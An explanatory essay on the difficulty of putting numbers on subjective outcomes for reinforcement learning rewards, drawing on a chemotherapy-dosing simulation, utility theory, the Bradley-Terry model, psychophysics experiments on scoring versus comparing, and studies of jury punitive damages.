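# Why people struggle to put numbers on subjective outcomes, and when rewards can be measured

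## What a reward number claims

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions with larger rewards become more likely. In a game the reward can be the score, and in a shop it can be based on sales, but no instrument measures how good an essay is or how much a side effect matters, so a person has to choose the number. Someone who sees at once which of two essays is better may have no idea whether the difference is worth two points or twenty.

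Medicine has some of the hardest cases. In *Reinforcement learning design for cancer clinical trials* (2009), Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng used reinforcement learning to search for good chemotherapy schedules. They simulated 1,000 patients with an invented, generic cancer and gave each one randomly chosen monthly doses for six months. In the simulation, a higher dose shrinks the tumour but poisons the patient, while a lower dose lets the tumour grow but reduces toxicity. Tumour size and toxicity both raise the risk of death. The program had to learn from these records which dose suits a patient in a given condition, and for that it needed one number per patient per month.

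Zhao and colleagues set the reward at −60 if the patient died. For survivors, they added two scores. The first was 5 if toxicity fell by at least 0.5 on the simulation's scale, −5 if it rose by at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The second applied the same rule to tumour size, except that it was 15 if the tumour vanished. They justified the high penalty for death by noting that most late-stage trials treat survival as the main outcome, which supports a large number but doesn't explain why it should be 60.

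In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011), Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues called the −60 "a rather arbitrary number". They counted four thresholds and eight scores in the scheme, and argued that in medicine such a function "will always be subject to debate". They also wrote that Zhao and colleagues had noticed that these numbers strongly influenced the results, but Zhao's 2009 paper only calls the effect of changing the numbers "unclear" and recommends further study.

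Some of the effect is easy to work out by hand. Over a single month, ignoring toxicity, a cautious dose that changes nothing earns 0. An aggressive dose that either removes the tumour (15) or kills the patient (−60) earns on average 15(1 − p) − 60p, or 15 − 75p, where p is the probability of death. This is above zero when p is below 20%, so a program with these rewards should accept up to that risk of death for a cure. If the designers had written −600 instead, the limit would have been about 2.4%. Choosing −60 therefore amounts to setting a policy on acceptable risk, though few people would recognise it as one.

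Designers still choose such numbers by hand. The radiotherapy program in *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning* loses five times as much reward for killing a healthy cell as it gains for killing a cancer cell. In *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies by Integrating Reinforcement Learning*, which covers dosing a drug for a blood disorder, the designers fixed weights of 10, 7 and 5 for different aspects of a patient's blood counts. No single set of weights is right for everybody. *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* points out that some patients care more about symptoms and others more about side effects, and that it is hard to elicit those preferences accurately. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still describes clinical rewards as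 challenging to design, because clinical outcomes have so many dimensions.

### Rewards, labels and utilities

A reward is the number a learning system tries to maximise. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives the example of a thermostat that receives 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. A thermometer reading is enough to determine that reward. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), the longer journal version of the 2011 critique, lists other rewards that arise naturally, such as the time people wait for a lift or the distance a walking robot covers. It contrasts these with football, where a corner kick is worth less than a goal and more than a throw-in, but it is hard to put real numbers on the differences.

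A reward label is a reward value attached to one particular output or outcome. It may come from a measurement or from a rater, a person (or a model standing in for one) who judges outputs. Raters can give a rating, which is an absolute score for one item, or a comparison, which is a judgment of which of two items is better. Raters can't label every reply a chatbot might write, so developers train a second program, called a reward model, on a limited set of labels to predict the reward for the rest.

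Utility, unlike a reward, is a number for how good an outcome is to someone, on a scale where differences between the numbers have meaning. A reward can be very wrong as a statement of what a patient or a reader wants, but it cannot be wrong within a training run, because the program pursues whatever reward it is given. When designers cannot measure what matters, they use a proxy, a quantity they can measure, and hope that the two rise and fall together.

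Why use numbers at all? One could just tell the program that a cure is better than no change and that no change is better than death. The trouble is that the same action does not always lead to the same result, and that results arrive over time. A standard program tries to maximise the average, over everything that might happen, of the total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. (Zhao and colleagues set γ to 1, so that month six counted as much as month one.) Averages and sums need quantities. There is no average of "cured" and "dead" until someone has decided how far apart they are.

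Cheng and colleagues are right that the standard method demands more than some decisions need. To pick the best action, a program only has to know which action ranks first. But something still has to produce the ranking, and when actions have uncertain results, that tends to depend on the sizes of the rewards.

### Order, distance and zero

The psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by which features of the numbers carry information. On an ordinal scale, only the order does. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of chess commentators, who mark moves with six symbols from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. Numbering the symbols 1 to 6 would not make the step from 1 to 2 equal to the step from 5 to 6. On an interval scale, equal gaps mean equal differences, but the zero is a convention. In Celsius, the rise from 10° to 20° equals the rise from 20° to 30°, but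 20° is not twice as hot as 10°. On a ratio scale, zero means none of the thing, so "twice as much" makes sense, as it does for money, waiting time and the number of clicks. Interval and ratio scales are both cardinal, which means they carry distance as well as order.

When a choice involves chance, the distances between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose one rater scores three outcomes 0, 1 and 5, and another scores them 0, 4 and 5. Both rank the outcomes the same way. A program must then choose between getting the middle outcome for certain and a coin toss between the worst and the best. The coin toss is worth 2.5 on average under either set of scores. A program trained on the first rater's scores should therefore take the coin toss, because the middle outcome is worth only 1, while a program trained on the second rater's scores should take the middle outcome, which is worth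 4.

Cheng and colleagues tried to compare treatments in the cancer simulation without using distances. Their rule doesn't require anyone to decide how many points of toxicity equal a point of tumour size. One course of treatment beats another if the patient survives the first and not the second. If the patient survives both, one course beats the other only when it is at least as good on both toxicity and final tumour size, and better on at least one. Otherwise the two are incomparable, and the program learns nothing from the pair.

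The approach worked reasonably well. Fürnkranz and colleagues found that the learned treatment had a lower death rate than constant or random doses, and the difference was statistically significant. To compare two doses, they simulated ten pairs of treatment courses, counted each dose's wins, and recorded a preference if the lead passed a statistical test. This method still weighs outcomes, because it gives a win by survival the same weight as a win by a slightly smaller tumour. A dose that did marginally better in nine pairs would win nine to one even if, in the tenth, it killed a patient whom the other dose would have saved.

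### What the utility theorem fixes

A classic result from the 1940s shows when distances between outcomes mean something. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set four conditions for a person choosing between gambles. The person can compare any two gambles. Their preferences do not run in circles. Any outcome, however good or bad, can be offset if its chance is small enough. And if they prefer one gamble to another, they still prefer it after someone mixes the same third gamble into both in the same proportion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who meets these conditions chooses as if they had attached a utility to each outcome and were picking the gamble with the highest average utility.

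The proof also shows how to find the numbers. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of the middle outcome is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Health economists put this choice to people directly and call the method the standard gamble. For the scores 0, 1 and 5 the probability is 20%, and for 0, 4 and 5 it is 80%. So the two raters above disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

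But the values 0 and 1 for the two ends were arbitrary. If a set of utilities u fits a person's choices, so does a·u + b, for any positive a and any b. For example, the utilities 0, 0.2 and 1 lead to the same choices as 100, 120 and 200. Choices therefore determine utility except for its origin and unit, which makes it an interval scale. The position of one outcome relative to two others is the same in every version. In this example, the middle outcome is always a fifth of the way from the worst to the best.

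The cancer rewards of −60 for death, 0 for no change and 15 for a cure don't mean that death is four times as bad as a cure is good. Adding 60 to all three gives 0, 60 and 75, which lead to the same choices, but the rewards for death and a cure no longer differ by a factor of four. The three numbers mean only that "no change" lies 80% of the way from death to a cure, which is equivalent to the one-in-five limit on risk. A critic who finds −60 arbitrary is right about the number taken alone, but a defender could reply that doctors and patients might sensibly discuss how it relates to 0 and 15.

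The origin can be moved freely when the number values a whole outcome, but not when a reward is given at every step of a task that can end early. Adding 10 to each month's reward adds 60 to the total for a patient who lives six months, but only 20 for one who dies after two, so the program is now rewarded more for prolonging life. In such tasks, the zero of the monthly reward has a meaning because it fixes what an additional month is worth.

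Someone asked to rate an essay or a chatbot's reply has to give a number on a scale whose zero and unit their preferences do not determine. Even a perfectly consistent person, with precise views on every gamble, has no utility of 6 to report until they invent a zero and a unit, and someone else with the same preferences may invent different ones. The theorem also provides no way to equate one person's unit with another's.

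Real people's preferences may not meet the theorem's conditions. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) trace the idea that all preferences can be quantified through the philosophers Frank Ramsey and Jeremy Bentham, and treat it as an assumption the field inherited without establishing it. They note that a minority of economists think preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. Lambert's textbook adds that preferences drift, that the visual layout of the options affects them, and that measured preferences may be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Each of these problems breaks a condition of the theorem or makes it unclear which preferences the theorem applies to. If the conditions fail badly enough, no set of numbers reproduces what the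 person would choose. Reward numbers can still be useful in that case, but the theorem doesn't justify them.

### Scores from comparisons

Since order is easier to give than distance, developers of chatbots mostly collect comparisons and let a formula turn them into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a score r and ties the chance of winning to the difference:

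P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A and B have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. If A scores 1 point higher than B, A wins 73% of the time. Developers train a reward model on many pairs in which a rater has picked a winner, adjusting the model to make the raters' picks as probable as possible under the formula.

The Bradley-Terry formula derives distances from rankings by using inconsistency in the raters' choices. If A beat B every time, the formula would push their scores apart without limit, so the gap has a finite size only because B sometimes wins. A Bradley-Terry difference therefore measures how reliably raters pick one item over the other, not how much better it is. If two replies are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, and 99% of raters choose the clean one, the gap is about 4.6. If another pair differs in whether the advice is any good, but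 the subject is hard and only 60% of raters choose the better reply, the gap is about 0.4. A program trained on these scores will treat the spelling mistake as more than ten times as important as the quality of the advice.

The scores also still have no fixed zero point, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every difference, and so every predicted win, unchanged. Chatbot training data leaves even more undetermined, because raters compare replies to the same prompt (the user's request). No rater judges a poem about a goldfish against an answer about income tax, so one could add 3 to the score of every reply about tax, leave the poems alone, and fit the comparisons exactly as well. Comparisons within one prompt therefore fix only the differences within that prompt. A reward model can give the poem 2.0 and the tax answer 1.0, but the labels don't support the conclusion that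 the poem is better.

This does little harm in the usual kind of training. The chatbot cannot choose its prompts, only its reply to each one, so adding a constant to the scores of all replies to a prompt makes no difference to which reply is best. It does cause problems when somebody uses the scores as absolute grades, for example by filtering a large collection to keep every reply that scores above 1.5.

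### Reliable numbers and valid ones

A label is unreliable if repeating the measurement gives a different result, and invalid if it measures the wrong thing. The −60 in the cancer simulation is reliable because the program returns it for every death, so only its validity is in doubt. An essay's word count is also reliable, but it is a poor measure of quality. With human raters, one can check reliability by having the same person judge the same item again (test-retest reliability) or by having different people judge it (inter-rater agreement). Good results on both checks don't establish validity, because raters who all favour long answers will agree with each other and make similar judgments a week later.

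For ratings it helps to write the sources of error down. Let q be how good an item seems to a certain rater, on a scale that the raters share. A simple model of the number they report is

rating = a + b·q + e

Here a is the rater's leniency, which shifts all their scores up or down, and b is how widely they spread their scores. Some people use the whole range from 1 to 7, while others rarely go outside 4 to 6. The last term, e, varies between occasions with mood, fatigue and what the rater has just read. Together a and b describe the rater's calibration, which is how their sense of quality maps onto the numbers of the scale. They are the origin and unit that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves arbitrary. Two raters with different calibrations need not disagree about anything, and neither has made a mistake.

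Pooling scores from different raters can reverse their preferences. Suppose Anna would give reply X a 5 and reply Y a 6, while Ben, who is stricter, would give X a 3 and Y a 4. If Anna rates only X and Ben rates only Y, the data set contains a 5 for X and a 4 for Y, and a reward model trained on it learns to score X higher, even though both raters prefer Y. A common fix is to subtract each rater's average from their scores and divide by the spread of those scores. This works if every rater saw a similar mix of items. If Anna's scores were high because she read better replies, the fix removes a real difference in quality.

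Asking one person to compare X and Y avoids the problem, because a cancels and b, being positive, cannot change which one ranks higher. The comparison is still affected by e, so when two replies are close in quality, the same rater may choose X in the morning and Y in the afternoon.

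## Judging tones, circles and distances in the laboratory

People have trouble putting numbers on tones, circles and distances between cities, even though each has a correct number that an experimenter can look up. This trouble can't be explained by differences in what raters value, as it might be when two raters give an essay, whose true quality nobody knows, a 4 and a 6. People usually do better when they only have to say which of two items is higher, larger or farther.

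### About six tones

In the basic task, which psychologists call absolute identification, a person hears or sees one item at a time and has to give the number assigned to it. The items differ in a single respect, such as pitch. Miller (1956) collected the early results in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. In one experiment, Pollack played tones between 100 and 8,000 cycles per second and told listeners the correct number after every answer. When there were only two or three tones, listeners never confused them, and with four they rarely did. With five or more they often confused them, and with fourteen they made many mistakes.

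Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and every doubling of the options adds a bit. A tone drawn from fourteen carries 3.8 bits, but the information in listeners' answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits as Pollack added tones. Since 2 to the power 2.5 is just under 6, a listener can sort tones into about six classes without error.

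People can tell apart many more tones than they can identify. Changing the range of frequencies by a factor of about 20 had little effect on Pollack's result. A listener who can identify five high tones in one series and five low tones in another cannot identify all ten when they form a single series, even though the tones are no harder to tell apart. The limit therefore seems to come from assigning numbers to tones rather than from hearing them.

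People judged other properties about as well, conveying 2.3 bits about loudness (five levels) and 1.9 bits about the saltiness of water (four levels). Miller found an average of 2.6 bits, or six to seven classes, across all the single properties he listed. He noted that psychologists had long used seven-point rating scales on the intuition that finer ones add little, and he thought Pollack's results supported this intuition.

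A longer scale doesn't help either. Hake and Garner asked people to judge the position of a pointer between two marks. In one version people could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in another they could choose only among the positions the experimenters used. The answers conveyed about 3.25 bits in both versions, enough to distinguish roughly ten positions.

Some musicians with absolute pitch exceed this limit and can identify 50 or 60 tones, which Miller admitted he could not explain. People can also distinguish more items when the items differ in several ways at once. In one study, listeners heard sounds that varied in six properties, including loudness, pitch and duration, and rated each property separately. Together their answers conveyed 7.2 bits, enough to distinguish about 150 classes. But that is only 1.2 bits per property, little more than is needed to tell high from low.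 An essay also varies in many ways, so a reader may notice far more than six grades of difference, but a reader who has to combine them into one overall score is again judging on a single scale.

### Judging each item against the last

Miller suggested relative judgments as one way round the limit. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, argue that people make relative judgments even when an experimenter asks for absolute ones. In their model, listeners judge how far the new tone is from the previous one and add that difference to the previous correct answer, rather than relying on a lasting memory of how each tone sounds. In Stewart's example from *Absolute Identification Is Relative*, if the last tone was number 4 and the new one is three steps higher, the listener answers 7.

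The errors come mostly from turning the difference into a number. In the model, this step adds a fixed amount of noise, and all the possible answers share a limited capacity. More possible answers therefore lead to more mistakes, and spacing the tones more widely doesn't help. Listeners hear the direction of the change more easily, and got it wrong in only 1.2% of answers in one of Stewart and colleagues' own experiments.

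The best evidence for the model is a peculiar pattern of errors. People's answers lean towards the item just before and away from items further back. The model produces both effects from one assumption, which is that traces of earlier differences leak into the current one. If Sₙ is the correct number for the current item, the average answer is roughly

Sₙ + α₁(Sₙ₋₁ − Sₙ₋₂) + α₂(Sₙ₋₂ − Sₙ₋₃) + …

where the α's measure the leakage and shrink with age. Suppose α₁ is 0.2, the older traces are negligible, and the tones are 2, then 7, then 5. The last step was down by 2, but a fifth of the earlier rise of 5 leaks in, so the listener perceives a fall of only 1 and answers 6. The answer has moved towards the 7 and away from the 2.

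People seem to need recent items as references for judging new ones, rather than having good absolute memories that recent items merely bias. Stewart and Chater asked people to identify eight levels of loudness and played each one at random as either a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed from one trial to the next, the previous sound influenced the answer less. If that influence were only a bias, weakening it should have made people more accurate, but they became less accurate. This makes sense if they needed the previous sound as a reference and found it hard to compare a hiss with a tone. In another experiment, Luce and colleagues found that listeners confused neighbouring loudness levels less often when the loudness changed in small steps from one trial to the next.

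The theory is probably too strong. Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, pointed out that people are unusually accurate after very large jumps, which the model did not explain well. Stewart replied that the model does predict this when fitted to each person's individual answers, though it underestimates the effect. The model fits better if it assumes that people sometimes compare an item with the one two places back. He conceded that if any earlier item could serve as the reference, the model would include long-term memory, and he suggested treating relative and absolute accounts as two ends of a continuum. Some older experiments also found that the scale used one day affected answers the next, so people must retain some absolute information overnight. More recently, *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reported two experiments as evidence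 against relative judgment in this task.

There is little doubt that sequence effects exist, whoever is right about memory. Stewart and colleagues knew of no absolute identification experiment without strong ones. A rater may therefore score a mediocre essay differently after reading a brilliant one than if they had read the mediocre essay first. Sequence effects are related to anchoring, the influence of an earlier number on a later estimate, which also affects jury awards.

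Essay raters also get no feedback, whereas Pollack's listeners were told the correct number after each answer. Stewart and colleagues suggest that people without feedback use their own last answer as the reference. If so, a score that is one point too high tends to raise the next score too, and the error can persist through a run of items.

### Seven tasks, scored or compared

If people judge by comparing, it might be better to ask them for comparisons. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers, who were randomly assigned either to see one item at a time and give a number, or to see two items and pick the one with the higher number. Five of the tasks had a correct answer: the area of a circle as a share of the box around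 it, the number of misspelled words in a paragraph, a person's age from a photograph, the distance between two American cities, and the pitch of a piano note. In the other two, workers judged advertising taglines for a product and the relevance of images to the search query "Internet".

To compare the two groups, Shah and colleagues converted the scores into an order. If a worker estimated 800 miles for one pair of cities and 500 for the next, the researchers counted that as a judgment that the first pair was farther apart. They then counted how often each group got the order wrong, with a tie counting as half an error. For taglines and search results, where nobody knows the right order, they counted how often workers disagreed with each other.

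Direct comparisons produced fewer errors than scores in all seven tasks. For distances, the order that came from scores was wrong 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, against 17% for direct comparisons. The median worker took 305 seconds to score and 84 seconds to compare. For taglines, the error rates were much closer, at 31% for scores and 29% for comparisons. Comparing was faster in every task, but each comparison covers two items with one answer, so part of the time saved may come from giving fewer answers.

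The distance result should be treated with caution, because the researchers later published a different one. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, describe the same seven tasks, and most of the times match to the second, so these look like the same experiments. Several of the error rates have changed:

| Task | Scores, 2014 | Comparisons, 2014 | Scores, 2015 | Comparisons, 2015 |
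|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle areas | 18% | 6% | 17% | 6% |
| Ages | 17% | 13% | 17% | 13% |
| Distances | 46% | 17% | 20% | 17% |
| Spelling mistakes | 46% | 40% | 42% | 40% |
| Piano notes | 31% | 20% | 29% | 20% |
| Taglines | 31% | 29% | 42% | 44% |
| Search results | 27% | 22% | 35% | 31% |

In the 2015 figures, the large gap for distances shrank to three points, and scoring did slightly better than comparing for taglines. With only about fifty workers in each group, gaps of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The time for scoring distances also fell, from 305 to 144 seconds. Comparing had a large advantage in both papers only for circles and piano notes. It doesn't guarantee accuracy on hard tasks either, since workers who compared paragraphs for spelling mistakes were still wrong 40% of the time.

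### Why scores do not contain the comparison

In theory, asking workers for scores should never be worse than asking them for an order, because scores contain both an order and the distances between items. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, also guarantees that no manipulation of data can add information. So it seems that one could always collect scores, discard the distances and be left with an order as good as any the workers could have given directly.

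This argument assumes that people compare two circles by estimating both areas and subtracting, but Shah and colleagues conclude that they don't. The theorem holds for any set of data, but people score and compare using different mental processes, and scoring can add errors that comparing does not. This fits the experiments on tones, where listeners nearly always knew whether a tone had gone up or down but still gave the wrong number.

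Shah and colleagues derived each order from two scores by the same worker, so differences in calibration between workers can't explain why scoring did worse. Ties may account for part of the gap, but otherwise scoring must have increased the error that varies from one judgment to the next. The disadvantage of scoring should be larger when raters with different calibrations score different items.

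### When scoring still wins

A comparison has less noise but also carries less information, at most one bit, while a score out of 100 could in principle carry more than six. Which matters more depends on how the judgments are combined. Shah and colleagues worked this out for a simple model in which each item has a true value and each judgment adds random noise to it. Let n be the number of judgments, d the number of items, σ_c the typical noise in a score and σ_o the typical noise in a comparison. (The subscripts stand for cardinal and ordinal.)

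With scores, each item receives n/d of them, and averaging gives an expected squared error per item of

σ_c² · d/n

With comparisons, the error is harder to calculate. Shah and colleagues proved that, for the best possible method in the worst case, it lies between

0.0008 · κ · σ_o² · d/n and (5/κ²) · σ_o² · d/n

Here κ is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an item wins a comparison when it is better by the largest gap the model allows. As p approaches 1, κ approaches 0 and the upper limit grows very large. This is because, as in the Bradley-Terry model, if one item always wins, the results don't show how much better it is.

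Both errors are proportional to d/n, so which method is better depends only on the noise, not on the number of items or judgments. Comparing is certain to be more accurate when (5/κ²)·σ_o² is smaller than σ_c², and scoring is certain to be more accurate when 0.0008·κ·σ_o² is larger than σ_c².

The range between those two conditions is wide. If p is 90%, comparing is certain to win only when a score is about 25 times as noisy as a comparison, and scoring only when its noise is less than 1% of the noise in a comparison. Almost any real task falls between the two, where the theorem doesn't determine which method is better. The 2015 paper states the rule in a more general form and notes that finding the exact boundary would take tighter bounds.

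A standard large-sample calculation gives a more usable threshold. If the items are close in quality and raters compare every pair equally often, the error from comparisons is about 0.79·σ_o²·d/n. Comparing is then more accurate than scoring whenever σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c. If people compared items by scoring both and subtracting, σ_o would be 1.41 times σ_c, and scoring would be more accurate. Direct comparison therefore has to be at least 20% less noisy than subtracting two scores to be the better method. The error rates imply a reduction of roughly 40% for circles and about 15% for ages, if we treat all pairs in a task as equally far apart. So comparing is the better method for circles, while neither method is clearly better for ages.

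Shah and colleagues also checked the trade-off on data from three tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers from each group, estimated the true values from their answers, and rescaled the estimates so that only relative distances counted. The squared error was lower with comparisons than with scores for city distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling mistakes, scores had a slightly lower error (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was far smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons can therefore recover the relative distances between items as well as their order, even though no worker stated those distances.

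These figures are identical in both papers, which is odd because the error rates changed. When the city distances were ordered by score, the rank correlation with the true order was only 0.085, so about 46% of pairs were in the wrong order. That agrees with the 2014 error rate for single workers. It is hard to reconcile with the 2015 rate of 20%, since averaging five workers should reduce errors, unless a few wild guesses ruined the averages.

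Comparisons, unlike scores, also need planning. If workers compare items only in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third and so on, small errors accumulate. Shah and colleagues proved in 2015 that the total squared error then grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of items, but only as the square if workers compare all pairs equally often. Their 2014 paper recommends trying both scoring and comparing on a few items with known answers, measuring the noise and then choosing, which is sensible for circles but can't be done for essays because nobody has the answers.

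### Information in arbitrary scores

All of this treats a score as the truth plus random noise. Real raters also have their own calibrations, which may be more complicated than a shift and a stretch. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, proved that a rater's scores can be more informative than the ranking they imply, even when the calibrations can be anything at all.

In the simplest case, there are two papers and two reviewers, and each reviewer scores a different paper. Neither reviewer compares the two, so a method that uses only each reviewer's ranking has to pick at random. Suppose reviewer A would give the better paper a 9 and the worse one a 7, while reviewer B would give them a 4 and a 1. If the papers are assigned at random, A is equally likely to get the better paper, making the scores 9 from A and 1 from B, or the worse one, making them 7 from A and 4 from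 B. A's score is higher in both cases, so picking the paper with the higher score is right half the time.

Wang and Shah proved that no fixed rule is guaranteed to beat a coin toss. Their solution is to randomise, picking the paper with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(x)) / 2

where x is the gap between the two scores and w is any function that rises with the gap from 0 towards 1, such as x/(1 + x). When the scores are 9 and 1, the gap is 8 and w is 8/9. The rule picks the higher score, correctly, with probability 17/18. When the scores are 7 and 4, the gap is 3 and w is 3/4. The higher score now belongs to the worse paper, and the rule avoids it with probability 1/8. The average of 17/18 and 1/8 is 53.5%.

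The rule works because the gap is larger when the lenient reviewer has the better paper. The two gaps differ by 8 − 3 = 5 points, which is the 2-point difference between A's scores for the two papers plus the 3-point difference between B's. Both differences are positive as long as each reviewer would score the better paper higher, whatever their scales look like. A large gap is therefore weak evidence that the paper with the higher score is better.

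The gain of 3.5 percentage points is small, and can be much smaller. If A would give 91 and 90, and B would give 2 and 1, the gaps are 90 and 88 and the rule is right 50.006% of the time. In the first example, a function w that jumped from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between 3 and 8 would be right almost 75% of the time, but choosing it requires knowing something about the reviewers' scales. With the original rule, a majority vote over 101 independent pairs of reviewers like A and B in that example would be right about 76% of the time. If there were no random errors, one reviewer who read both papers would be right every time.

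Protecting against bad calibration makes a rule less accurate when calibration is good. Wang and Shah simulated two reviewers who both reported the true values, so trusting the higher score was always right. Their rule, with the same w, was right only about 62% of the time. When one reviewer added a full point to values between 0 and 1, the rule was right about 54% of the time, while trusting the higher score was no better than chance.

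Correcting reviewers' calibrations directly can also do harm. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, programme chair of a large machine-learning conference in 2012, who tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Wang and Shah point out that reviewers often score too few papers for their personal scales to be estimated, and that real scales may not follow the simple formula the correction assumes.

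The proof depends on random assignment. If an editor always sent the weaker papers to A, the worse paper would always get the higher score, and the rule would do worse than a coin toss. The proof also needs scores that agree with the reviewer's own ranking, although Wang and Shah extend the result to some kinds of random error. They had in mind careful work such as peer review and excluded quick online tasks, where hurried workers may give scores that contradict the order they would choose. It would take an experiment to find out whether people who judge AI answers are consistent in this way. The two reviewers must also agree about which paper is better, because otherwise there is no shared ranking to infer from the scores.

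## Jurors asked for punishments in dollars

American jurors who set punitive damages often don't know where the scale ends, unlike a reviewer who scores papers out of ten. In a civil case, a jury can first award compensatory damages, which repay the injured person for the harm. If the defendant behaved badly enough, the jury can add punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. *Punitive Damages* describes two identical lawsuits against BMW that had the same Alabama judge but different juries. One jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, and the other awarded none.

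The two juries may have disagreed about how badly BMW had behaved, or they may have turned the same judgment into different sums. An experiment in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) helps to tell these explanations apart. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), a law article, gives many of the details.

### Ten cases and three scales

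The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and gave each of them ten short cases in which a customer had sued a company. In one, a six-year-old girl swallowed many allergy pills from a bottle whose safety cap failed much more often than other manufacturers' caps, and the company had ignored a warning about it. In another, a 75-year-old woman hurt her back while following an exercise video. In every case the company already had to pay $200,000 in compensation, so the only question was what to add as punishment.

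One group rated how outrageous the company's behaviour was, from 0 ("completely acceptable") to 6 ("absolutely outrageous"). A second group rated how severely to punish the company, also from 0 to 6. A third wrote an amount of money in a blank. The researchers varied the size of the company and, in four cases, the seriousness of the injury, which made 28 versions of the ten cases.

Demographic groups ranked the cases in almost the same order. Sunstein and colleagues compared average punishment ratings by gender, ethnicity, income and age, and every correlation between groups was above 0.96. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) Women were slightly more severe than men, by about 0.4 of a point.

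But averages over large groups hide a lot of individual variation, and a jury has only twelve members, so the researchers simulated juries. For each version of a case, they drew twelve answers at random and took the median, the middle answer, as the verdict. They then repeated all 28 trials with new juries and checked how well the two sets of verdicts matched. They did this for many pairs of sets, and again with juries of thirty. They also compared each set of verdicts with the community's view, which they took to be the median dollar award among everyone who had judged the case in dollars.

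| Scale | Match between 12-person juries | Match between 30-person juries | Match of 12-person juries with the community's dollar award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Punishment | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| Dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Juries that answered in dollars agreed poorly with each other. When a large company had sold the allergy pills, 95% of the simulated awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million. The last column shows a more surprising result, that twelve people's ratings from 0 to 6 predicted the community's dollar award better than twelve people's dollar amounts did.

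The correlation of 0.42 somewhat overstates how erratic the dollar juries were, because a few enormous awards can greatly lower a correlation. Sunstein and colleagues accept a finding by Eisenberg and colleagues, who studied real verdicts, that the logarithms of awards are fairly predictable. (On a logarithmic scale, $10 million is as far from $1 million as $1 million is from $100,000.) So jurors who answer in dollars are still somewhat consistent. But Sunstein and colleagues reply that defendants have to pay the award itself, not its logarithm. Similarly, if a learning program maximised the average of raw awards like these, the rare huge ones would dominate what it learned.

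### Scaling without a modulus

When psychologists ask people to rate the loudness of sounds on a scale with no upper limit, they usually set a reference first, called the modulus. They play one sound, tell everyone to call it 5, and ask them to number the other sounds relative to it. Without a modulus, people choose their own, and their numbers can differ widely even though the ratios between them are much the same. Sunstein and colleagues argue that jurors setting punitive damages are scaling without a modulus. Zero dollars has a clear meaning, but the scale has no top, and nobody tells the jurors what any particular wrong is worth.

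Suppose two jurors, Clara and David, agree that the second of three cases is twice as bad as the first, and the third is five times as bad as the first. Clara starts from $100,000 for the first case, so she awards $200,000 for the second and $500,000 for the third. David starts from $1 million, so he awards $2 million and $5 million. His awards are ten times hers, even though they agree on how the cases compare. If Clara hears only the worst case and David only the mildest, the worst gets $500,000 and the mildest gets $1 million. Real courts work roughly this way, since a new jury hears each case, and the simulation copied this arrangement.

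If a judge tells both jurors that the first case is worth $300,000, their awards no longer differ. Both award $600,000 for the second case and $1.5 million for the third.

In symbols, let s be how bad the conduct is and m the juror's private unit. The award is m·s, give or take some error, and taking logarithms gives

log(award) = log m + log s + e

This is the same formula as for a rater's calibration, with log m as the leniency. A fixed reference case gives every juror the same m. If each juror judged many cases, one could instead estimate m from their awards and remove it, but a real juror usually judges only one.

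Jurors given a reference case can still disagree about ratios. If Clara thinks the third case is five times as bad as the first and David thinks it is twenty times as bad, the judge's $300,000 leads to awards of $1.5 million and $6 million. The gap grows with the distance from the reference, so a second reference case near the top of the range would help. Similarly, Sunstein and colleagues argue that telling jurors a merely objectionable act is worth $200 would leave them unsure what to award in most serious cases. The error e also remains, since the same juror might answer differently tomorrow. Somebody also has to choose the $300,000. Doubling it doubles every award, and the jurors' agreement about ratios can't be used to work out what it should be.

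An experiment by Saks and colleagues, described by Sunstein and colleagues, provides some direct evidence that references work. Participants set awards for pain and suffering, and their awards varied much less when they first saw the average award for such injuries, the usual range, or a few examples.

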